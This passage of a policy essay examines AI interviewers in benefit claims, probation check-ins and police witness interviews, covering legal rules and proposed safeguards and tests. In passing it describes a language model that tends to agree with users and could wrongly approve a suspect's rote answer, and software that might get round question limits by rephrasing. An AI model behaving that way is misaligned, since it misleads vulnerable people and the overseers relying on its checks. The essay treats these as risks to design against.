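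A routine conversation has to become an interview under caution when known facts give reasonable grounds to suspect the claimant of an offence and the questions turn to it. An overpayment alone is not enough, since claimants and officials both make honest mistakes. The serious offence, which carries up to seven years in prison, requires dishonesty. An official who moves from the routine question of how many people live with a claimant to why she hid one of them is therefore asking about a crime.

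Software makes it harder to say when suspicion began. A caseworker who picks up the phone may know nothing about the caller, but a program can read her file, earlier calls and any data matches before the call begins. If those records show a man paying the bills at her address, there may be grounds to suspect her before the first question. No English court appears to have decided whether grounds can exist in a database that no official has read. The department should not benefit from that uncertainty, because it chose what to connect to the software. If she confirms in a "routine" call what the records already suggested, a judge should consider excluding her answers under section 78 of PACE.

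### Who may ask about food benefits

American law also limits who may conduct a SNAP interview. The U.S. Code's *Administration* section on the program requires states to certify households using merit-system staff, meaning civil servants hired for ability and not for political loyalty. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Program administration and personnel requirements*, these employees "shall perform the interviews," and volunteers and other outsiders may not, with exceptions for cases such as disaster victims. An AI interviewer is not a state employee, so it cannot lawfully replace one without special federal permission.

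The rule responds to problems with private contractors and has little to do with coercion. According to the Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), a toolkit for states, too many people handled each case in earlier experiments with contractors, and many of the contractors' staff did not know the program well enough. Those failures cost the federal government a great deal of money and harmed many applicants. *SNAP Merit Staff Preserve Program Integrity*, a fact sheet from the anti-hunger group FRAC, adds that merit staff are well trained and nonpartisan. A language model might be more accurate about the rules than a new contractor was, but it could also repeat one misreading in every case.

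The rule protects claimants less than it seems to, because the same federal regulation allows people who do not work for the state to carry out fraud detection, including investigating cases and helping to prosecute them. Under American law, a contractor may therefore investigate whether the shop assistant committed a crime, although only a civil servant may interview her about whether she qualifies for food benefits. Software could take over the questions that might lead to prosecution before it takes over those about eligibility.

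### What the federal memos allow

States already use software for much of the work around the interview. The Food and Nutrition Service's February 2025 memo, *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP*, lists tools the agency accepts as long as states notify it. Arizona's voice agent routes calls and takes the periodic reports that households must file, transcribing their spoken answers. Georgia's voice and digital agents accept changes of address and household composition in several languages, then flag the case for a merit worker, who makes any update that needs judgement. Kentucky's virtual agent processes reports without a human when nothing has changed, and it records a spoken signature.

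Any AI not on that list needs the agency's approval first. The state must explain how it will limit bias and how the tool will affect access to the program and the work of merit staff. It must also describe how it would audit the tool's actions in an individual case if the claimant appealed. If the tool would conflict with the SNAP statute, the state needs a demonstration project, a trial that must include a robust evaluation and cost the federal government nothing extra.

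In May 2026 the Food and Nutrition Service invited states to apply for a different kind of trial. Its *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) allows them to propose demonstration projects that test "non-merit personnel for certification actions". The memo does not mention AI, software, automation or interviews, though the 2024 toolkit counts interviewing as a certification function. It approves no trial and does not repeal the merit rule. It responds to guidance from the federal personnel office, which gave states more freedom over staffing where no other law requires a particular method. SNAP's statute appears to require one, and the Food and Nutrition Service said it was still reviewing how the guidance and the statute fit together.

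"Personnel" in the memo ordinarily means people, and the memo does not replace the separate approval that the February 2025 guidance requires for new AI. Even so, some states will probably read the memo as an opening for AI interviewers. North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS) has applied the personnel office's guidance only to people, such as merit-hired workers who take temporary jobs in another county. A state could still ask to test an AI interviewer, since neither memo forbids asking.

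As of December 2026, the agency did not appear to have announced a trial in which software conducts the interview, and no lawsuit against the memo appeared to be public. A challenger could cite a court's decision against pilot projects that banned buying soda and candy with SNAP. The judge reasoned that the government could not use pilots to waive Congress's own definition of food, which the judge contrasted with administrative obstacles. The agency would answer that a staffing rule is such an obstacle.

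States have a strong financial reason to apply. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, the federal share of states' SNAP administrative costs was due to fall from 50% to 25% on 1 October 2026. Propel, which makes a benefits app, says in *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* that voice agents are largely capable, technically, of conducting eligibility interviews, but that states lack specific guidance. A trial would be worth running if it compared software with merit staff on wrong denials as well as speed. Applicants should be able to choose a human interviewer, because those who are wrongly refused may go hungry while they appeal.

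### Probation check-ins by phone

The UK government's September 2025 press release *New remote face scanning tech to monitor offenders and cut crime* announced that the English probation service would pilot remote check-ins in four regions. People on probation would record short videos on their phones, AI would confirm their identity, and they would answer questions about their behaviour and recent activities. Concerning answers would trigger an "instant red alert" to probation staff.

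A year later, the Ministry of Justice's *Check-In with your probation officer (E-Supervision)*, an official transparency record, described a much narrower use of AI. Amazon's Rekognition software compares a still from a five-second video with a photo on file and reports a pass or a fail. Probation staff review every check-in and decide what to do about a mismatch. Only people in risk tiers D to G can use the service. The record describes no AI that chooses questions or judges answers, so the check-in is not an AI interviewer. The record covers only the face comparison and does not explain the alerts in the press release, which may come from something as simple as a ticked box.

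Two passages in the record also conflict on whether the ministry stores both the video and the still or only the still. People who must submit recordings of themselves should be able to find out which is true.

*Remote face-scanning in probation*, the charity Revolving Doors' critique of the pilot, was written by a former probation officer. She asks whether officials could treat someone who refuses to use the app, perhaps out of fear of handing data to the state, as breaking the terms of probation, which can lead to prison. She also points out that about 5% of people in Britain have no smartphone and that a false mismatch could lead to an unnecessary intervention. People may open up to chatbots, she writes, but those in the studies that show this had chosen to talk and were not under a court order to do so. She proposes making the app optional, with no punishment for refusing.

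She concedes that many probation appointments amount to a brief greeting followed by paperwork. For a low-risk person with a job, a check-in by phone may be better than a bus journey to such an appointment. But an officer who knows someone can notice that he is in trouble and help him, and a remote form is likely to miss the trouble.

The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Do We Want a High-Tech Future for the Probation Service?* warns that the technology will go beyond checking faces. It notes that the government's 2025 sentencing review, led by the former minister David Gauke, expected "AI agents" to plan supervision and possibly chatbots to talk with the people under it. If that happens, English case law on admissions made to human probation officers will become important. In *R v Elleray* (2003), the Court of Appeal let prosecutors use admissions of rape that a man had made to a probation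 officer preparing his sentencing report. The court added that prosecutors should think carefully before relying on such admissions, because offenders need to be frank with probation staff. It also said that judges can exclude them as unfair. A chatbot that kept a word-for-word record of every conversation would make such evidence far easier to find, so the case for excluding it should become stronger.

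### A partner moves in

Suppose the shop assistant now receives SNAP, and the last form she signed, in June, listed only her in the household. She phones a voice agent like Georgia's to report that her boyfriend has moved in. Georgia's agent would record the change and flag it for a merit worker. A more capable one might ask follow-up questions, as in this invented call.

| Question | What the answer decides | Can the agency insist? | Who should ask |
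|---|---|---|---|
| Who lives with you now? | Her current benefit | Yes | Software |
| Do you buy and cook food together? | Whether he counts as part of her household | Yes | Software, with a caseworker judging the answer |
| What does he earn? | Her current benefit | Yes | Software |
| When did he move in? | When the change took effect, and perhaps whether the June form was false | Only as far as her current benefit depends on it | A caseworker |
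| Why wasn't he on the June form? | Whether she lied | No | An investigator |

Her answer about the date can turn the call into an investigation. If she says he came last week, the June form was correct. If she says March, she has given the agency evidence that the form was false, and the next question about the months before June is investigative, however the software labels it. The last question, why she left him out, is the most clearly investigative, because her reason doesn't affect what she should receive this month.

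Unless the agent had threatened her benefits, an American prosecutor could use her answer to that last question, because she was not in custody and did not claim the privilege. Under the 2003 memo, an investigator could ask for the answer but not demand it. In England and Wales, her remark about March could give grounds to suspect an offence, so she should be cautioned before anyone asks her to explain it. Once the phone agent asks about her motives, it is doing an investigator's work, though the department might object that an agent for reporting changes has no duty to investigate.

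Her remark may also have an innocent explanation. Under the reporting rules in many states, she did not have to mention him between scheduled forms, so only the June form is in doubt. An unmarried couple who buy and cook their food separately can count as two households. "Moved in" may mean that he started staying over on weekends in March. If the software reads back "So he has lived with you since March, is that right?", she may well say yes, as most people did when the chatbot in the NORC survey summed up their answers.

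Benefit claimants are fairly often accused of withholding information. In one case before the West Virginia Office of Inspector General, fraud investigators claimed that a woman had withheld information about her household and income for almost two years, and asked that she be disqualified from SNAP.

The software should therefore ask only about the present. If the shop assistant volunteers that he came in March, it should save the change so her benefit can be corrected, ask nothing more about the past, and hand over to a caseworker. If the next person on the line is an investigator, she needs to know that before she speaks. USDA's *Core Requirements* tells SNAP interviewers to treat the conversation as confidential, but the statute makes household information available to police and prosecutors who ask for it while investigating a breach of the program's rules, so a voice agent would mislead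 her by saying the call is private.

Legislators should go further and bar prosecutors from using any answer that a claimant had to give to software in order to keep her benefits, unless they are prosecuting her for lying in that answer. If the bar covered only her own words, a cheat could not escape trial by admitting everything to the voice agent, because prosecutors could still use a lease, payslips or a neighbour's evidence. The agency could also still recover the overpayment. Scale partly justifies giving her less protection when a human caseworker asks, since a caseworker stumbles on a few suspicious dates in a week, while a state could have software ask every household on its books when each person moved in. But a threat to her food money is just as strong when a person makes it, so the better rule would cover both.

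## Safeguards a deployer should build in

A rule that keeps an answer out of court helps the shop assistant only if somebody challenges the answer in time. Most American defendants plead guilty before that happens. In England and Wales, more than 90% of criminal cases finish in the magistrates' courts, where, as Calder and colleagues point out, the people who rule evidence inadmissible also decide guilt. They must disregard what they heard, but it may still influence them. It is better to stop the software from asking an improper question. A deployer can do this by enforcing a limit in ordinary code outside the language model, where nothing in the conversation can change it.

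### What the law requires so far

In 2021 a group of experts published the Méndez Principles, international standards for effective interviewing named after Juan Méndez, a former UN Special Rapporteur on torture who had proposed them. They call on states to replace confession-seeking with interviews that build rapport and use open questions, with safeguards such as access to a lawyer and a record of the session. Interviewers should also look out for vulnerable people. The principles are not legally binding, and they assume a human interviewer, since they treat interviewing as a profession that needs specific training. A deployer can adapt the training requirement by testing an AI interviewer as strictly as it would test a new detective before letting it question anyone.

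The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, which an annex lists by purpose. The list includes recruitment software, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give software that scores applicants' written or spoken answers as an example. The list also includes software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. An AI interviewer that only prepares a benefits file could claim an exemption, but not if its output materially influences the decision, as a record of who lives with a claimant probably would.

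The law-enforcement entries cover lie detectors and tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, among others, but not questioning itself. The draft treats collecting, structuring and transcribing information as separate from evaluating its reliability, so a police AI interviewer that only takes an account is probably not high-risk. It would become high-risk if it rated a witness's credibility. As a result, software that scores applicants for cashier jobs has to meet stricter duties than software that questions a murder suspect without scoring him. Under the draft, a deployer can't avoid the rules by putting the questions in one program and the scoring in another, because the Commission would assess both together. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. The Commission consulted on the draft until July 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version by December.

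The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Police follow separate data-protection rules on what to tell people. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

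These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The regulation left most of the disclosure duties in Article 50 alone. Deployers now only have to support their staff's understanding of AI, where before they had to ensure it. By October 2026 only one of the technical standards that would help companies show compliance had come out, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

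From December 2027, public bodies will also have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they first use it. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Commission method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately, on a four-level scale, without averaging across rights. Police forces should use this method even for software outside the high-risk list, so that faster service for burglary victims does not offset a suspect's loss of the right to silence.

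### Opening the interview

Every AI interviewer should open by stating who will read the answers, in words the language model cannot change. A police system could say, "This is a computer program working for the police. Detectives will read your answers, and a court may hear them." On the phone, the software should repeat the statement when the subject changes, because it can't stay in view. In the EU, the statement would also satisfy the duty under Article 50 of the AI Act to disclose that the questioner is a machine.

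The deployer should test the statement by asking volunteers, after a practice interview, who they think will read their answers. This would show much more than asking whether they noticed it. The statement can fail because people treat it as small print or because the model contradicts it. If the shop assistant types "Is this just between us?", the software should reply with another fixed sentence rather than let the model compose something reassuring.

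A suspect also needs the warning and a check that she understands it. Ferguson and Leo's check, in which she explains each right in her own words, is a good starting point. But people can repeat a sentence they don't understand, and a language model that tends to agree with users may mark the repetition as correct. It would be better for the software to describe a friend who has been arrested and doesn't want to answer questions, then ask the suspect what the friend can do. After two wrong answers, the software should hand over to a person.

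The deployer should compare this check with an officer's warning in a trial that includes people with intellectual disabilities and people questioned in their second language. Psychologists should score how well each person understood, without knowing which warning that person received.

### Stopping, and knowing when to stop

The right to silence offers little protection if the software doesn't notice when someone claims it. A separate program should read each answer before the language model does and check only for signs that the person wants to stop, see a lawyer or talk to a human. When it finds one, the software should stop the questions and offer those choices in fixed words. Developers can test the program on the many remarks in court judgments that courts had to interpret, including those they found too vague. People with different accents should read these remarks aloud, along with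 several hundred variations.

Speech recognition may garble a suspect's refusal, so the software should treat any answer it cannot make out as a possible refusal. If every "maybe" brings up the same confirmation box, a tired suspect may start pressing "continue" without reading it, so a second ambiguous remark should end the session.

Limits on the length of questioning help satisfy the voluntariness test and, in England and Wales, section 76 of PACE. The breaks required by Code C limit how long a suspect can be questioned without rest, but the software also needs a limit on how often it may return to one topic. Two attempts should be enough, because a third mostly tests the suspect's endurance. Ordinary code should count the questions, the minutes and the words in each message.

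The deployer can test these limits with a simulated suspect who answers "I don't know" to everything, and count how many times the software asks again. The most likely failure is that the software gets around a limit by rephrasing the question. "Where were you at nine?" and "Tell me about your evening" can be the same question, so the counter has to compare meanings as well as words. The counts should also be tied to the suspect and the case, so that an officer can't reset them by starting a new session.

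### What the software may mention

If software has to put evidence to a suspect, the most secure way to limit it to items an officer has checked is to have the model choose from a list and ordinary code print the officer's wording. Some vendors may offer a looser arrangement, where the model looks up documents in the case file before it replies. Calder and colleagues note that this reduces invented content but doesn't eliminate it.

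The deployer could test the block by creating a fictional case file with gaps in it and having volunteers ask, in as many ways as they can, what the police know. Testers would check every claim the software makes against the file. They should check its questions most closely, because a question such as "Why did your card open the door at 9.14?" implies that the card did open the door. The block would still let through a checked item that later proves wrong, such as a test result the laboratory withdraws, so the software should reload the list before each interview.

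Interviews with witnesses need a similar check for leading questions, and the chatbot that Li and colleagues built for research interviews shows how it could work. One program wrote each message, and others audited the conversation. In early pilots without the audits, the chatbot drifted and skipped required follow-up questions. With the audits, every pilot interview covered all its topics. One audit checked that each message stayed on topic and contained exactly one question, and could send it back for rewriting. It didn't look for leading questions, but a police version could check each message for details the witness hadn't mentioned.

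Another audit kept the chatbot asking follow-up questions until the answers covered each topic. That would be dangerous in a police interview, where an AI interviewer has to accept "I'd rather not say" as a complete answer.

A check that sounds accurate may still let through a lot of bad questions. Suppose the model writes a leading question 5% of the time, an interview has 30 questions, and the check catches 90% of the leading ones. The leading questions it misses make up 0.5% of all questions, so about one interview in seven contains at least one. If the check catches 99%, about one interview in 67 does. The deployer should therefore base its pass mark on the share of whole interviews that contain a leading question.

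The deployer also needs to run enough tests. If the software makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten interviews without a mistake are consistent with a failure rate of more than 20%, while 300 would indicate a rate below about 1%, provided the test witnesses resemble real ones.

A language model that checks its own questions may miss its own mistakes, so the deployer should check them with a different model or, for simple cases, ordinary code. Human interviewers should label a sample of the questions without seeing the results of the automated check. The check also has to cover remarks that aren't questions, such as "That's a very clear description." The software should choose its acknowledgements from a short list of phrases such as "Thank you, please go on." If the check rejects three drafts in a row, the software should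 ask a fixed question such as "What happened next?"

### Keeping a full record

A judge deciding whether a confession was voluntary, or whether a witness supplied a detail herself, needs an exact record of the exchange between the person and the machine. The deployer should save the audio and every message with its timestamp, along with the model's instructions, version and settings, the documents it could read, and the drafts that the checks rejected.

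The deployer should keep the audio even when there is a transcript. Calder and colleagues explain that some speech-recognition tools pass their output to a language model, which corrects the grammar and decides who said what. Changing "I didn't do nothing" to "I did nothing" preserves the meaning, but other corrections can alter it, so the deployer should also keep the uncorrected transcript.

An independent expert should test the record by picking interviews at random and trying to reconstruct each one, including the reason for every question. Running the software again won't prove what it asked, because language models can give different answers to the same input, and the vendor may have changed or withdrawn the model. The contract should forbid updates without notice and require the vendor to keep old versions available. Police should keep the whole record until the case and any appeals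 are over, because the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs is too short for evidence.

### Letting people edit their answers

Li and colleagues built their chatbot to test whether people would protect their privacy if they could revise a transcript before researchers saw it. The chatbot interviewed 188 American adults about using AI in job interviews, which some regard as cheating. The researchers randomly assigned them to submit the transcript unedited, to edit it freely, or to edit it with help from an AI that highlighted identifying details. For each detail, the AI offered a placeholder or a vaguer phrase, such as "young adult" instead of "18 years old".

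People who edited with AI help removed 41% of the identifying details in their transcripts. Those who edited freely ended up with 2.6% more, because some used the chance to explain themselves further. The final transcripts averaged 0.11 identifying details per message with AI help, 0.26 with free editing and 0.25 with no editing. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly. The two editing groups felt equally in control of their privacy, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much people had revealed. The stakes were low, however, and the results may not carry over to subjects such as illegal activity.

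This kind of editing suits research because someone studying how people use AI doesn't need to know which school a participant attended, but a detective may need that detail. If the cleaner replaced "the loading bay on Mill Street" with "a loading bay", she would protect someone's privacy but spoil her evidence. Free editing is worse because a few people used it to change an answer, for instance by replacing 2018 with 2023. If a witness did that a day later, nobody could tell whether she had corrected a mistake or been influenced by talking to a neighbour.

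The AI's suggestions would also cause trouble in witness statements. Of the 148 edits in the group with AI help, 146 were of the two kinds the AI offered. That works well for removing names, but a witness who accepted the software's rewording as readily would sign a statement in the software's words.

The software should let witnesses and suspects correct mistakes by adding a dated note to the record, without changing the original. The police can then remove addresses or bystanders' names from copies they give to other people, as long as they log each removal.

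### Handing over to a human

The software should hand over to a human when a person asks for one, seems distressed or vulnerable, or gives grounds to suspect them of an offence. Several rules depend on this handover, including the right to a lawyer and the English duty to caution. It also protects people such as a benefit claimant whose answer about when her boyfriend moved in raises questions about a form she completed earlier.

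Software can detect a request from a button or a few words. Vulnerability is harder to spot, so the software should ask everyone the same plain questions at the start, such as whether they want help with reading or someone to sit with them. It should judge distress from what people say, not from their faces or voices. Under the Commission's draft, even transcription software that flags changes in tone may count as emotion recognition, which the Act treats as high-risk and mostly bans at work. When someone appears to admit an offence, the software should ask nothing more about it.

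Deployers can test these safeguards by having actors play frightened or confused callers at different hours and measuring how long a human takes to answer. The safeguards fail if nobody is on duty at three in the morning. They can also fail less obviously if a manager, facing the staff shortages that led the deployer to buy the software, shortens the queue by making the program less sensitive to distress. Changing that setting should need approval from someone outside the manager's department.

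The person who takes over from the AI should receive the transcript, not a summary. A summary that begins "Caller appears evasive" would pass on a suspicion that the caller never had a chance to answer.

### Limits on reusing the answers

To prevent a change of purpose like the one in *Estelle v. Smith*, the deployer should label each interview with the purpose the person was told at the start, and the system should block any other use unless an official records a legal ground for it. A detective's search would then not return a person's answers to a jail's health questions.

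The deployer should also limit what the vendor can do with the data. Li and colleagues told participants that OpenAI, whose models ran the chatbot, would not train on their data and would keep it for no more than 30 days. A police force should get at least these terms in its contract and keep its own copy of the data for the court.

The deployer can test the barrier by storing a fictional interview and trying to open it from accounts that shouldn't have access. The most likely leak is through copying, such as when someone pastes a line from a health interview into a custody note without its label. A software barrier also can't override a court order or a statute that gives the police access, so the opening statement should never promise more privacy than the law allows.

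### What the safeguards cost

Some people will quit partway through, as some applicants did in the Philippine hiring experiment, and each warning or comprehension check gives them another chance to leave. The safeguard is working when a suspect leaves, but if a witness leaves, the police may lose the only description of a thief. The deployer should count the witnesses who quit and compare them with what happens to similar witnesses without the software, some of whom would have waited weeks for an officer.

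When witnesses stay on the line, an officer can recover some of the details that the software may not ask about, but each handover reduces the savings. If software takes 1,000 calls a week and hands over 200 of them for 15 minutes each, the force needs 50 hours of staff time a week for those calls, spread across all the hours when people call.

These restrictions also weaken the case for buying a language model. An AI interviewer that may not mention evidence, praise an answer, return to a subject more than twice or introduce a detail is quite close to ChatCharlie, which collected good first accounts with fixed questions. A language model can still follow up on a witness's own words and handle unexpected answers. A deployer should run a trial to find out whether this produces better evidence, and use fixed questions until then.

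### When human review becomes a formality

Deployers often answer worries about AI by promising that a person will check the results. The objection is that this person will soon approve everything because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output over one's own judgement. Milne and May describe automation bias as a documented risk in criminal investigations and add that experts rely on AI more when its output looks confident and well formatted, as a neatly typed witness statement does.

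No published experiment appears to have measured automation bias in people who review interviews that an AI conducted, and the best experiments come from other fields. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 80% and 20% of the time. Checking a statement against a recording is easier than reading a mammogram because the reviewer can just listen, but only if she has time.

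Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is unlikely to do much. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisation chart does not prove oversight, and that a deployer needs a named reviewer with the authority to decide, set triggers for intervening and a record of what happened. A deployer could have all of these and still have a reviewer who clicks "approve" all day. A reviewer who handles 60 interviews in an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each, which is too short to hear most of them in full.

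A human reviewer should listen to the recording of the interview and note the main facts before she sees any summary or statement that software wrote, so that she has her own judgement to compare with it. The deployer should also secretly add statements with known errors to the review queue and publish how many its reviewers catch. If they catch few, the deployer should stop describing the process as human review and either give reviewers more time or stop letting software write the statements.

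### A specification for an AI witness interviewer

This specification is for software that takes first accounts from adults who, like the cleaner, saw something but are not suspects. It excludes children, victims of sexual or domestic abuse, and emergencies. The software receives no case file and writes no statement. Anyone can choose to be interviewed by an officer instead, within a few days. The pass marks are proposals and do not come from any law or existing standard.

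| Requirement | Test | Proposed pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People know who will read their answers | Ask 200 volunteers after a practice interview | 95% name the police, and 90% also mention a court |
| The free account comes first, without interruption | Inspect 300 full test interviews | All 300 |
| No new details, and no praise or confirmation of answers | Trained interviewers read the same 300 | None |
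| The software stops when people want to stop | 3,000 spoken and typed refusals, plus the stop button | 99% of refusals, at least 98% for every accent group, and every press of the button |
| It doesn't press | Simulated witnesses who keep saying "I don't know" | No subject more than twice, and no interview over 30 minutes |
| It hands over to a human | Actors call at all hours of service | A human answers within two minutes in 95% of calls |
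| It stops when a witness admits an offence | 200 interviews with actors who do so | No further question about the offence in at least 198 |
| The record is complete | An outside expert reconstructs 50 interviews | All 50 |
| Accounts are accurate | Randomised trial with a filmed incident, against trained officers and a fixed script, with a second interview a week later | Accuracy within two percentage points of the officers, and more correct details than the script |
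| Witnesses finish | Compare drop-out with officers' phone interviews | No more than five points higher in any age or language group |
| Reviewers notice errors | Plant errors in 5% of the transcripts they check | They catch 90% |

The accuracy trial would be the most expensive test, because detecting a difference of two percentage points would probably take several times as many participants as the ChatCharlie experiment had. Police forces could share the cost, since they would be buying much the same product. They should publish the results whether or not the software passes.

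A force should repeat the cheaper tests whenever the vendor changes the model, and run the refusal and handover tests every month regardless. If the software fails any test, officers should take the accounts themselves until it passes.
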